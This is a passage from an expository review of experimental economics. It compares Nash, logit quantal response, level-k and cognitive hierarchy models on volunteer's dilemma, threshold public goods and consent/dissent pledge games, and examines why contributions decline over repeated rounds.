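| 7 | 25% | 11% | 31% | 11% | 29% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 27% | 11% | 29% |
| 51 | 20% | 1.4% | 27% | 11% | 29% |
| 101 | 35% | 0.7% | 27% | 11% | 29% |

The Nash equilibrium predicts behavior very poorly in large groups. In a group of 51, it predicts a chance of almost one half that nobody volunteers, but at the observed volunteering rate of 20%, a group with no volunteers would almost never occur. Goeree and Holt used these data to illustrate their explanation, and the logit column supports it. Volunteering falls as groups grow to about seven and then shows no clear trend.

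The cognitive hierarchy model can do nearly as well, but only with a low $\tau$. In groups of seven or more, only level-0 players volunteer, so the model predicts the same 11% and 29% as in the linear game. The logit model is better in groups of three and five, where the cognitive hierarchy prediction drops too quickly.

None of the models predicts rates as high as the 65% and 58% observed in the smallest groups. These rates come from 23 and 31 people, few enough that chance could explain much of the excess over one half. The rates for groups of 5 to 51 come from 21 to 34 people each, so the fluctuations beyond a group size of seven mean little.

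A larger one-shot experiment, *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), used groups of 3 to about 100 and two costs of volunteering. The higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. This favors level-0 players over logit noise as the source of volunteering in large groups, because level-0 players choose at random and ignore the cost, while the logit floor falls as the cost $K$ rises. The individual volunteering rate also did not fall steadily with group size, contrary to the predictions of both the Nash and the logit equilibrium.

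### Twenty rounds with the same payoffs

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game for twenty rounds with the payoffs of the worked example. The online textbook chapter *Application* refitted their data with a single precision parameter, $\lambda$, for all group sizes and estimated it at 11.1, almost identical to the original estimate of 11.0. The error parameter, $1/\lambda$, is 0.09, about a tenth of the benefit.

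| Group size | Volunteered | Nash | Logit, $\lambda = 11.1$ | Cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 75% | 67% | 64% |
| 3 | 39% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 31% | 24% | 31% | 36% |
| 9 | 19% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| 12 | 19% | 12% | 20% | 13% |

As in Franzen's data, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, although the Nash equilibrium predicts the opposite. The logit model with one fitted parameter and the cognitive hierarchy model with $\tau$ fixed in advance are both off by nine or ten percentage points in a typical row, compared with 13 for Nash. The cognitive hierarchy model does surprisingly well for averages over twenty rounds.

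The row for groups of three is the most informative. The Nash rate is one half, so the logit equilibrium is also one half at any level of noise. Players at level 1 and above are indifferent. All the models therefore predict 50%, but people volunteered in only 39% of 720 decisions. Something other than noise or shallow reasoning must be lowering the rate. Goeree and colleagues considered duplicate aversion, a dislike of volunteering when somebody else has also volunteered. They also considered warm glow, but a positive warm glow would raise the predicted rate and make this row harder to explain.

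They added these motives mainly because individual volunteering rates over the twenty rounds varied much more than they would if everyone had the same logit probabilities. Some people volunteered persistently and others hardly at all.

### When several people have to give

With a threshold above 1, a gift is wasted if too few others give or if enough others already do. Goeree and Holt consider a case with ten players, in which the public good is worth 6, giving costs 1 and $\mu$ is 1. In the logit equilibrium, 43% of players give when three givers are needed, 56% when five are needed and 27% when eight are needed. Raising the threshold at first makes each gift more likely to be decisive, but eventually makes success so unlikely that fewer players give. They prove that, with enough noise, giving always rises and then falls as the threshold increases, while the chance of reaching the threshold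 falls throughout. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes had found in an experiment that groups failed more often when more givers were needed.

If groups that reach five givers can earn a further benefit by reaching eight, the predicted share of givers rises from 56% to 73%, even though a threshold of eight on its own attracts few givers. Goeree and Holt point out that Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal had derived the rise and fall in 1988 from a model in which players make no mistakes but each privately feels a random amount of joy from giving. Here too, the data cannot show whether the noise comes from mistakes or from tastes.

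Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986) ran threshold games with seven players, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5. When three givers were needed, 51% gave, and when five were needed, 64% gave. If the other six players all give with the same probability, the chance that exactly two of them give is at most 33%, and giving raises a player's expected payoff only if that chance is above 50%. The same limits apply to the chance that exactly four give, which is what matters when five givers are needed. Giving therefore always lowers a selfish player's expected payoff, so a logit player gives at most half the time, and in the level-k model nobody above level 0 gives. The 64% who gave when five were needed were 45 of 70 people. If each person had given with probability one half, 45 or more would have given only about 1% of the time.

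In a follow-up to the game that needed five givers, only 26% gave, although the number of players, the threshold and the payoffs were the same. A model that predicts giving from these alone cannot account for both results unless its parameters change between the two groups of people.

### A new precision for every game

In *Quantal Response Equilibria in a Generalized Volunteer's Dilemma and Step-level Public Goods*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa (2015) estimated a separate $\lambda$ for each of 18 treatments, including Franzen's, those of Dawes and colleagues, and an early version of Goeree, Holt and Smith's. They conclude that quantal response equilibrium predicts the data at least as well as Nash equilibrium.

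The model has one free parameter, which is fitted in each treatment to a single number, the share who gave. It can therefore match exactly any share in the range it allows, and it does so in 11 of the 18 treatments. In the other seven, the observed share lies outside that range, and the closest prediction is 50%. The shares outside the range include the 64% in the game of Dawes and colleagues and the 39% in groups of three. The 11 exact fits are much weaker evidence for the model than the seven misses are against it, although several of the misses are small.

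The estimates of $\lambda$ run from 0 to 27.8. Part of the spread comes from units, since the benefit was 100 in Franzen's game and 1 in Goeree, Holt and Smith's. But $\lambda$ also varies within Goeree, Holt and Smith's experiment, where it is 0 for pairs, 10.6 for groups of six, 27.8 for groups of nine and 12.0 for groups of twelve. The high estimate for groups of nine is a minor problem, because raising $\lambda$ from 11 to 28 in a group of that size lowers the predicted rate only from 24% to 19%. The estimate of 0 for pairs is a bigger problem, because it implies that people in pairs ignored the payoffs entirely while people in groups of six responded to them.

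Kawagoe and colleagues also state that quantal response equilibrium explains the data better than level-k, but their paper estimates only the quantal response model.

### Level-k against quantal response

A later experiment, *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019), compared the two in a version where volunteering costs some players more than others. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, players with the higher cost volunteer more often, because each player's rate has to keep the other indifferent between volunteering and not. Diekmann tested this in 1993. In one of his games, the benefit was 100, and volunteering cost one player 10 and the other 50. Nash equilibrium predicts that the low-cost player volunteers 50% of the time and the high-cost player 90%, but he observed 95% and 19%.

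Kawagoe and colleagues refitted Diekmann's data and ran nine new games with students at Chuo University in Tokyo. The new games had groups of two or three, costs of 200 and 400 yen, and benefits of 350 to 1,800 yen. Their level-k models put everyone at the same level and added logit noise. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit. The rows for coin tossing and for a mixture of levels are calculated from the numbers of volunteers reported in the paper.

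| Model | Diekmann, 243 choices | Chuo students, 306 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | −280.4 | −237.3 |
| Coin tossing | −168.4 | −212.1 |
| Everyone at level 2, with noise | −157.8 | −210.4 |
| Everyone at level 1, with noise | −143.2 | −205.8 |
| Logit equilibrium | −126.0 | −202.4 |
| Mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2 | −128.7 | −199.8 |

Logit equilibrium does better than both of the paper's level-k models on both data sets. It also does about as well as a model of inequality aversion with two more parameters. The journal version, *Asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* (Kawagoe, Takizawa and Yamamori, 2023), adds regret aversion to the comparison and again finds that quantal response equilibrium explains the data best.

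Level-k allows players to reason to different depths, so it can predict that only the high-cost player volunteers. Kawagoe and colleagues criticize the model for never predicting this outcome, which occurred in up to 42% of groups, but their criticism holds only if both players are at the same level. In their first two-person game, level-1 players volunteer and level-2 players do not, whatever their costs, so a high-cost player at level 1 who meets a low-cost player at level 2 will volunteer alone.

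In the Chuo data, the best-fitting mixture has 48% of people at level 0, 31% at level 1 and 21% at level 2. It requires no noise beyond the random choices of level 0, and it fits slightly better than logit equilibrium even after a penalty for its one extra parameter. In Diekmann's data, the best-fitting shares are 29%, 41% and 30%, but logit equilibrium fits better, by a wider margin. The direct evidence therefore doesn't clearly favor either model. Neither predicts the students' choices much better than a coin toss, which suggests that payoff differences had little to do with most of their choices.

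### Beliefs that come from experience

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people know from the start how often the others give, but in a repeated game they could learn this by watching. *Quantal response models in step-level public good games* (1998), by Offerman, Schram and Sonnemans, compares the equilibrium model with a naive Bayesian model on data from a threshold game. In the Bayesian model, players start with some belief about how likely a stranger is to give and revise it by Bayes' rule after each round. They are naive because they treat that likelihood as fixed, even though the others are learning too.

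For example, a player might start out as if they had already met four strangers, two of whom gave. If one of the four others gives in the first round, the player counts three givers among eight people and expects 38% of strangers to give. When both models allowed noisy choice, the naive Bayesian model gave the more promising results. This supports level-k's assumption that beliefs can be wrong, but naive Bayesians are wrong because they have met an unrepresentative few people, whereas level-1 players are wrong because they stop reasoning early.

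### People who play different equilibria

Threshold games can have dozens of equilibria, and Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, assumes that people disagree about which one is appropriate. The data come from experiments that Spiller and Bolle (2017) also describe in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*. Participants played in groups of four for eight rounds at each threshold from 1 to 4, with different group members every round.

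Selfish versions of both models have difficulty explaining behavior in the games that needed all four players to give. About 75% gave in treatments where giving cost every player 40% of the benefit, and more than 90% gave in treatments with lower or more varied costs. A level-1 player expects the other three all to give with a probability of only 1 in 8, which is too low to justify a cost of 40%, and so keeps the money. Every higher level does the same, so the level-k model cannot predict more than 50% giving. The logit equilibrium reached by starting from random choice and gradually reducing the noise also stays below 50%. With little noise, there is another stable logit equilibrium in which nearly everyone gives, but at a cost of 40% this means at least 93% of players, well above the 75% observed.

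Bolle fits a mixture of types. Between 10 and 20% of people always give, and about 5% never do. Another 10 to 30% play the equilibrium that earns the group most, in which the players with the lowest costs give and the others don't. The largest share, 50 to 65%, look for the best equilibrium that treats everyone alike. When all four players are needed, that means everybody gives, and when only one is needed, everybody randomises. Each person also departs from their chosen strategy sometimes, about 3% of the time in most of the data sets.

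Large groups in the volunteer's dilemma may also do better than Nash equilibrium predicts because some people always give. If these people make up 15% of the population, a group of 21 will contain none of them only about 3% of the time. Models with logit noise or level-0 play explain the same average rate of volunteering by assuming that everyone, or a share of people, volunteers at random. Repeated choices can separate these explanations, since someone who gives at random 30% of the time will almost never give in all eight rounds. Bolle's model fitted best when it assumed that people kept their type for all eight rounds with a given threshold, and worse when it let them change type in every round.

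A statistical test did not reject the model in five of the six data sets to which Bolle fitted it separately. But the model has seven or ten parameters in each, and some of the estimates are odd. In one treatment, the player with the lowest cost behaves as if giving cost more than three times what it really did. Bolle attributes this to preferences that depend on a player's role in the game, which would make it difficult to predict behavior in a game with new roles. Bolle did not fit a level-k or quantal response model to the same choices, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from types and how much from additional parameters.

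## Games in which pledges can be raised or lowered

In a one-shot threshold game, players have to guess what the others will do. If they can revise their pledges before these become final, they can observe and influence each other's choices. Tan, Breitmoser and Bolle (2010), in *Voluntary Contributions by Consent or Dissent*, used two games of this kind to compare level-k directly with logit equilibrium.

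In both games, three players each pledge between 0 and 10 euros to a pool that pays each player $m$ euros for every euro pledged. In the consent game, pledges start at zero and can only rise. In the dissent game, they start at 10 and can only fall. Players move at the same time in each round, and the game ends when nobody changes a pledge. Tan and colleagues compare the two games to organ donation in Germany, where people opt in, and in Austria, where they are donors unless they opt out.

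### Why equilibrium giving differs

In the consent game, the last player to raise a pledge pays for it, and nobody raises theirs in response. Players who foresee this don't make the last raise, so the raise before it would get no response either, and so on back to the start. Selfish players therefore pledge nothing, whether $m$ is 0.4 or 0.6.

The dissent game is easiest to solve by starting from the lowest pledges. Suppose $m$ is 0.4 and everybody has lowered their pledge to 1 euro, which leaves each player with 10.20 euros. If one player cuts to zero, the other two are left with 9.80 each, so they cut to zero as well, and everybody ends with 10. Cutting from 1 therefore loses money. Cutting from 2 does too, because the others would follow to 1 and nobody would cut further. The same reasoning applies at every step up to 10, so everybody keeps the full pledge and earns 12 euros.

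When $m$ is 0.6, this argument fails at the first step. If one player cuts from 1 to zero, the other two still earn 10.20 each, more than if everyone pledged nothing, so they keep their pledges. The player who cut earns 11.20 instead of 10.80. Each player wants to be the one who drops out, so full giving is not stable, and a better public good leads to less giving in equilibrium. If players could pledge only everything or nothing, each would drop out half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and average giving would be 37.5%.

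The dissent game has many other equilibria, including one in which everybody cuts to zero at once. Tan and colleagues chose among them by taking the limit of the logit equilibrium as noise goes to zero. When $m = 0.4$, everyone gives the full amount in this limit.

### What players pledged

In the experiment, 204 participants in Germany each played twelve games in groups of three that changed every game. One game, drawn at random, determined their pay. Each person played either consent games or dissent games throughout, with one value of $m$ for the first six games and the other for the last six. The table gives average final pledges, out of 10 euros, for the consent game and the basic dissent game.

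| | Consent, $m=0.4$ | Dissent, $m=0.4$ | Consent, $m=0.6$ | Dissent, $m=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game of the experiment | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Games 1 to 6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Games 7 to 12 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 0 | 10 | 0 | below 10 |

At 0.4, beginners did nearly the opposite of what equilibrium predicts, giving 39% in the consent game and only 9% in the dissent game. Experienced players gave 19% in the consent game and 63% in the dissent game. These were different people from the beginners, because those who played at 0.4 in the last six games had played at 0.6 before. At 0.6, the difference between the two games among experienced players could easily be due to chance.

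Growing selfishness could explain why giving fell in the consent game, but not why it rose in the dissent game. A fall in random play could explain both. In a consent game, errors can only raise pledges, and they accumulate because each raise keeps the game open for another round. Someone who picks at random from the available pledges in every round ends up pledging about 8 euros on average, even if the other two players never move. In a dissent game, the same person ends up pledging about 2 euros or less, and the others have reason to lower their pledges too.

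*The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) found a similar effect in a game where groups build up a public good over many periods. Players put in more than the equilibrium amount early on. The stock then drifted down towards the equilibrium level if players could take money back out, but stayed above it if they could not.

Two further versions of the dissent game let players restart after it had ended, if all three voted to do so and each paid one euro. No group restarted when players could not see how the others had voted, but eight groups did when votes were visible, after pledges had fallen to zero. Average giving in their second attempt was 60% at $m=0.4$ and 78% at $m=0.6$. Tan and colleagues observed that some players responded to another player's cut by lowering their own pledge straight to zero, which removed any free rider's reason to vote against a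 restart. A cut to zero could therefore be an attempt to cooperate, although a model that ignores the restart vote would classify it as selfishness or error.

### Choosing a category before an amount

Tan and colleagues began with logit equilibrium. Because the game has several rounds, players in this version also take into account that everyone, including themselves, will choose noisily in later rounds.

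They then allowed a mixture of logit equilibrium players and players at levels 0 to 3, with noisy responses at levels 1 to 3. Each type has its own precision, and each person keeps the same type.

The third model, nested logit equilibrium, changes how players choose. A player first decides where to stand relative to the other two, and then picks an amount. There are five categories: below both of the others' pledges, equal to the lower one, between the two, equal to the higher one, and above both. Within a category, players follow the ordinary logit rule with precision $\lambda$. The probability of choosing category $r$ is

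$$\Pr(r) \propto \Bigl(\sum_{x \in r} e^{\lambda \pi^e(x)}\Bigr)^{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\kappa$ is 1, this is the same as ordinary logit.

In ordinary logit, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose all three players in a dissent game have the same pledge, and one of them believes that any cut would bring everybody down to zero, so that player sees all cuts as equally bad. Suppose also that staying is ten times as likely as any particular cut. With a pledge of 1 euro, only one cut is possible, so the player stays with probability 10/11, or 91%. With 2 euros, two cuts are possible and the probability is 83%. With 10 euros, ten cuts are possible and it falls to 50%, although the player faces the same choice between staying and cutting.

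If all three players reason this way, the chance that they all keep their pledges at 10 euros in the first round is only one in eight. Under nested logit, with $\kappa$ at 0.24, the value Tan and colleagues estimated, a player who stays with probability 91% at a pledge of 1 stays with probability 85% at a pledge of 10, so the chance that all three stay is about 61%. In the experiment with separate returns, Breitmoser found that people treat neighbouring gifts as similar, which is also evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives.

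### Which model fits where

The table gives each model's fit score, where lower is again better. The dissent columns refer to the basic version.

| Model (number of parameters) | Consent, games 1–6 | Consent, games 7–12 | Dissent, games 1–6 | Dissent, games 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (0) | 2815 | 2622 | 2275 | 1905 |
| Logit equilibrium (1) | 1772 | 1510 | 2332 | 1965 |
| Logit equilibrium with levels 0 and 1 (4) | 1636 | 1498 | 2307 | 1834 |
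| Logit equilibrium with levels 0 to 3 (8) | 1656 | 1351 | 2299 | 1850 |
| Nested logit equilibrium with level 0 (3) | 1840 | 1971 | 1966 | 1357 |

Level-k mixtures fit best in the consent games and nested logit fits best in the dissent games, both early and late. Nested logit also fits best in the two versions with restarts, and by such a wide margin that it comes first when the scores for all the games are combined.

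Adding altruism to logit equilibrium improved the combined score by only 67 points, from 16,057 to 15,990, whereas nested logit improved it by more than 2,100. The estimated weight on other people's earnings was slightly negative.

The scores for separate games are harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the consent and dissent games together, and about three quarters of the participants played dissent games. For example, logit equilibrium scores worse than random choice in the dissent games. If they had fitted it to those games alone, it could have scored about as well as random choice if they set the precision to zero.

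This also weakens the case against nested logit in consent games. It scores 3985 there over all twelve games, against 3068 for the best level-k mixture. But logit equilibrium with some level-0 players, which is nested logit with $\kappa = 1$, scores 3252, so nested logit fitted to consent games alone would have scored about 3250 or better. The comparison shows that the same $\kappa$ does not suit both games, but it is much weaker evidence on whether players in consent games reason in levels.

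Part of the level-k mixture's success in consent games also comes from its logit equilibrium players, who make up about a third of the fitted population in both halves of the experiment. Over all twelve games, the mixture scores 234 points better than logit equilibrium alone. In the basic dissent game, nested logit scores 742 points better than the best level-k mixture and uses fewer parameters.

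The level-k players in this comparison also never revise their beliefs about the others, which is a strange assumption in a game where they watch each other move. In Camerer and colleagues' model with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player starts out believing that 40% of others choose at random and 60% are at level 1. In the first round of a consent game, a level-1 player leaves the pledge at zero, while a random player does so only one time in eleven. After seeing somebody stay at zero, the level-2 player should lower the probability that this person is random from 40% to about 6%.

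Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, studied a cognitive hierarchy model in which players update their beliefs in this way. He tested it on a game in which people must work out from others' silence whether their own face is dirty. The model fitted significantly better than the version without updating, and about as well as logit equilibrium. A level-k model with the same updating might have fitted the data from Tan and colleagues' experiment better, especially in games that lasted several rounds.

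### How many players choose at random

In both kinds of model, the improvement with experience comes mainly from a fall in the share of random, or level-0, players, but the estimated shares differ widely even though the data are the same. In the best level-k mixture, the share fell from 47% in the first six games to 15% in the last six. In the nested logit model, it fell from 11% to 3%. Choices that the rest of a model cannot explain are assigned to level 0, so a model without a tendency to match others counts many of the matchers as random.

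Even a 3% share of random players could matter in a dissent game, where one player can lower the whole group's contributions. If 3% of players choose at random, about one group of three in ten contains at least one of them. If 11% do, 29% of groups contain at least one.

The estimated levels of reasoning are even less stable. When Tan and colleagues fitted all twelve games and allowed levels up to 2, they estimated that 47% of people were at level 0 and nobody was at level 2. When they added level 3, they estimated that 51% were at level 3 and 21% were at level 0. These estimates probably do not measure how far people reason.

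### Following the lowest pledge

Nested logit describes how people position themselves relative to others but doesn't explain why, which might be that they dislike giving more than others. In the consent games, beginners responded mainly to the higher of the other two pledges, while experienced players responded to the lower one. The lower pledge also gained influence with experience in the dissent games.

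If everybody matches the lowest pledge, giving stays low in a consent game, because the lowest pledge is still zero after one player raises. Giving stays high in a dissent game, because players start out equal and anyone who cuts expects the others to follow. This holds at both 0.4 and 0.6, which would explain why experienced players in the dissent game gave about the same at each value.

Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) had found the same habit earlier, in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*. Players in groups of five had 90 seconds in each round to change their pledges. Giving held fairly steady over ten rounds when pledges could only rise, but declined when they could also fall. In a second experiment, most players were willing to give as much as their group's lowest contributor, or slightly more. The steady giving differs from the decline in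 the consent games at 0.4, perhaps because the groups stayed together for all ten rounds.

The published version, *Voluntary contributions by consent or dissent* (Tan, Breitmoser and Bolle, 2015), explains the matching through people's preferences. It assumes that some people are selfish, others dislike inequality, and nobody knows anyone else's type. In the working paper, inequality aversion fitted worse than altruism, which itself added little, but that test did not allow for hidden differences between people.

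### A project with a threshold

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, found more support for quantal response equilibrium. As in the consent game, players gave in steps and could not take their gifts back, but the good was provided only if total gifts reached a threshold. The decision rules of the estimated quantal response model were qualitatively very similar to players' behaviour.

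Choi, Gale and colleagues (2008), in *Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination*, describe one version. Three players have one token each, and the good costs two tokens and is worth two to each player. Players can give in any of three periods and cannot take a token back. If one player gives early, the good needs only one more token, so another player can gain 2 by giving 1. This gives selfish players a reason to go first. They prove that if the number of periods exceeds the cost in tokens, and certain other conditions hold, the good must have some chance of being provided in equilibrium. In the experiments, groups provided the good 70% of the time when everybody could see everyone's gifts and 52% when nobody could, which suggests that being able to react to others helps.

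The verdicts differ partly because of the threshold. Battaglini and colleagues point out that when earnings rise smoothly with the total, nobody gives in equilibrium, even if players can add to their gifts. With a threshold, groups may succeed by making their gifts depend on what others have already given. Giving in the threshold game can therefore make sense for logit players, who respond to payoffs. In the consent game, a selfish logit player gives mostly by mistake.

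The number of options probably matters too. In the version with one token each, a player who has not yet given can only give or wait, so waiting does not lose probability to many similar options. In the dissent game, by contrast, a player at 10 euros can choose among ten different cuts.

The two tests also use different standards. Choi, Gale and Kariv used the quantal response model to judge how well a particular equilibrium described behaviour, and drew conclusions about the shape of people's decision rules. Tan and colleagues compared logit equilibrium with rival models to see which made the observed choices most likely. In the version with one token each, Choi, Gale and Kariv's standard is fairly easy to meet in the last period. If fewer than two players have given by then, each remaining player in a symmetric logit equilibrium gives half the time at any level of noise, as random players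 would.

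## Why giving declines over rounds

In the pledge games, the share of random players fell as people gained experience. In the ordinary linear game, average giving falls by about 2.4 percentage points a round. Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium cannot explain this decline in giving as they stand, because each makes the same prediction for every round. A model can produce a decline only if something in it changes between rounds, such as how carefully people choose, what they expect of others or what they know about the payoffs.

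### Drifting towards the logit equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues suggest that players move their gifts in the direction of higher earnings, but with errors. In the linear game, a player always earns $1-m$ more by giving one token less, so a gift changes according to

$$dx = -(1-m)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a random shock, as likely to be positive as negative, and $\sigma$ sets its size. Without shocks, every gift would slide to zero. With them, a player at zero can only move up, so gifts spread out above zero. Anderson and colleagues proved that this process settles at the logit equilibrium wherever it starts. In the linear game the error parameter $\mu$ is then $\sigma^2/2$.

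First-round gifts average about half the endowment, which is above the selfish logit equilibrium, so giving falls toward that equilibrium and levels off above zero. With $\mu$ at 4 tokens and $m$ at 0.4, the equilibrium is 5.6 tokens, or 28% of the endowment, which is about where an average ten-round game ends. The fall should be faster when $m$ is low, because each token then costs more to give, and Anderson and colleagues note that the decline is most marked in those games. Giving should rise if the equilibrium is above the first-round average, and it did when Recalde and colleagues set the dominant strategy at giving 7 of 10 dollars.

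The theory's weakness is that it does not specify how much adjustment happens in one round, so it is compatible with a quick or slow decline.

### Fewer mistakes or deeper reasoning

People might instead make a fresh logit choice in each round, with less noise each time. Suppose players choose at random in round 1, and the precision $1/\mu$ then rises by 1/36 a round. In the running example, average giving falls from 10 tokens to 8.4 in round 4, 6.9 in round 7 and 5.6 in round 10, or 2.4 percentage points a round. This agreement proves little, because the rate of 1/36 is a free parameter and one free parameter can always match one slope. But with the same rate, the model also predicts a fall of only 1.1 percentage points a round when $m$ is 0.75, and giving of about 5% after 60 rounds.

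Some direct evidence suggests that errors become rarer. In Bardsley and Moffatt's attempt to sort players into types, the chance of a random choice starts at 18.5% and falls significantly with experience (cited in Hausladen, Engel and Schubert 2026, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Houser and Kurzban also concluded that confusion accounts for more of the giving in early rounds than in late ones. Over ten rounds of their experiment, giving to computers fell by 32 points, while giving to people fell by 11. If people had changed only by becoming less confused, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. However, the comparison rests on five human groups.

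In the level-k model, giving could decline because experience raises players' levels. Selfish players above level 0 already give nothing, so their giving falls only when somebody leaves level 0. For average giving to fall from 49% to 27% of the endowment, the share of random players would have to fall from 98% to 54%. Conditional cooperators can keep giving less as their level rises. In the earlier example of players who give 60% of what they expect, a group that rose one level each round would go from giving 10 tokens in round 1 to 2.2 in round 4, a much faster decline than in experiments.

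A slower rise in levels of reasoning would fit the data better, but it would still mean that players expect others to give less because they have thought longer, even if they see nothing new. Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment can test this.

### Giving a little less than others

Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich play the running example for ten rounds, with new groups each time. In every round the students also stated how much they expected the other three to give on average, and earned a small reward if they were right. Each student separately filled in a contribution schedule, half of them before the ten rounds and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to the schedules. Fischbacher and Gächter could predict a student's gift in each round by combining the student's schedule with their stated expectation.

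Expectations followed a simple rule:

$$\text{belief}_t = 0.42\times\text{others' gifts}_{t-1} + 0.57\times\text{belief}_{t-1} + 0.12.$$

A student who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 8 would expect 9.1 next time. The weights on the earlier expectation and on what the others gave were much the same in both halves of the experiment, whereas the naive Bayesian players of the threshold games give each new observation less weight than the last.

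Students gave an amount between the one in their schedule and the one they expected from others. Since most schedules were below full matching, students on average gave less than they expected others to give. Seeing these smaller gifts, students lowered their expectations, which reduced giving again in the next round. If everyone followed the average schedule and the estimated rules, giving would start at the observed 8 tokens and fall by roughly a tenth each round, to 2.7 tokens in round 10.

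Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to find out which part of this process causes the decline. They started each simulation from the students' real first-round gifts and beliefs and replaced one part of the process at a time.

| How players give | How players form beliefs | Simulated giving |
|---|---|---|
| Match what they expect | Expect last round's average | Stays at 8 tokens |
| Match what they expect | Estimated rule | Stays close to 8 tokens |
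| Own schedule | Expect last round's average | Falls much faster than in the data |
| Own schedule and expectation, as estimated | Estimated rule | Follows the data closely |
| Average schedule for everyone | Estimated rule | Follows the data, but stops falling too early |

The second row counts against the idea that people climb levels. With exact matchers, giving falls only if expectations fall by themselves, and they barely do. Taken literally, the estimated rule lowers giving by at most 14% over nine rounds, while the students' giving fell by about three quarters. The last row shows that giving can decline without free riders, since identical people who each give a little less than they expect from the others will also end up giving very little.

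The close fit in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because the weights come from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. The schedules are more independent of those rounds, but people fill in similar schedules when their partners are computers, so their wish to give a bit less than others may not come from a concern for fairness.

Quantal response equilibrium also has trouble explaining these data. It assumes that players have correct beliefs about how much others will give. But in almost every round of every session, students gave less than they expected others to give, so their expectations were too optimistic.

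Falling expectations explain only part of the decline. In the second half of the experiment, the weight on the schedule rose from 0.39 to 0.61 and the weight on matching fell from 0.58 to 0.38, so students gave less for the same expectation. *The stability of conditional cooperation* also argues that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Players who don't understand the game can still learn from their earnings. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, tested a rule in which players keep doing what seemed to raise their earnings and reverse course when their earnings fall.

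Suppose that in the running example a player cuts their gift from 10 tokens to 8. If the others give the same as before, the player earns 1.2 tokens more and cuts again. But if the others' total also falls from 30 to 24, the player loses 2.4 tokens and ends up 1.2 worse off overall. The cut looks like a mistake, so the player goes back to giving more. Over many rounds the others' changes tend to even out, so giving drifts down, but slowly and with many reversals. When $m$ is 0.75, the player gains only 0.5 tokens from their own cut and loses 4.5 from the others' cut, so it is much harder to notice that giving less earns more. Burton-Chellew and West found this pattern across their 237 games, where giving fell faster when a player's own gift had more influence on their own earnings.

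The 2015 paper compared this rule with two others, in three versions of the game that gave players different amounts of information. Burton-Chellew described the results in PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015). Learning from one's own earnings significantly explained people's choices in all three versions. A rule in which players try to raise the others' earnings explained them in none. A rule in which players become more cooperative when their groupmates do was significant only in the standard game, and not when players learned more about their groupmates' earnings. Burton-Chellew thinks people in the standard game copy one another because they are unsure what to do. In an earlier experiment, people who had no instructions and thought they were dealing with a "black box" played much like people in the ordinary game. Nax and colleagues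 (2016) report that features of black-box learning persist even when players have full information.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin found that information about payoffs speeds up the decline, while information about what others gave has little or no effect. If giving falls because people see others give less, information about others' giving should matter more. The two kinds of information are not fully separate, though, because anyone who knows the payoff formula can work out the others' total from their own earnings. A player who gives 10 tokens and earns 26 can calculate that the others gave 30.

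*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) makes a similar comparison with a limited-information game but reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that simple learning cannot generate the contribution dynamics that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that the decline is not purely due to confusion and learning.

Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard (2012) combined the two explanations in *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*. Each simulated player has a collection of possible gifts. After every round, the player works out how well each gift would have done given what the others actually gave, copies the better ones, drops the worse ones and occasionally tries a new amount close to an old one. The player chooses a gift at random, but is more likely to pick one that would have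 done well.

Doing well need not mean only earning money. Players may put a weight $\beta$ on the group's average earnings, and may also lose $\gamma$ for every token by which their own earnings fall short of that average. In the running example, one more token in the pool costs the giver 0.6 and raises average earnings by 0.15. A player with $\beta$ below 4 therefore gives nothing. A player with $\beta$ above 4 gives at least as much as the others, and stops there if $\gamma$ exceeds $0.2(\beta-4)$, since giving more would put their earnings below the average. The same utility function therefore produces free riders, players who match the others and players who give everything. Learning explains why all of them start with scattered gifts and only slowly settle into their types. Arifovic and Ledyard report that the model reproduces the main regularities of repeated games, though it is considerably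 more flexible than a logit equilibrium with one error parameter.

### Small steps

Noisy adjustment and Arifovic and Ledyard's model both assume that a player's next gift will often be close to an earlier one, while ordinary logit does not. Breitmoser's correlated errors and Tan and colleagues' nested categories already suggested that people treat nearby amounts as similar within a single decision. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, argue that people also do this from one round to the next. They use data from Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, in which groups of four played 20 rounds with 40 tokens each. Most changes between rounds were smaller than 5 tokens, and increases were about as common as decreases.

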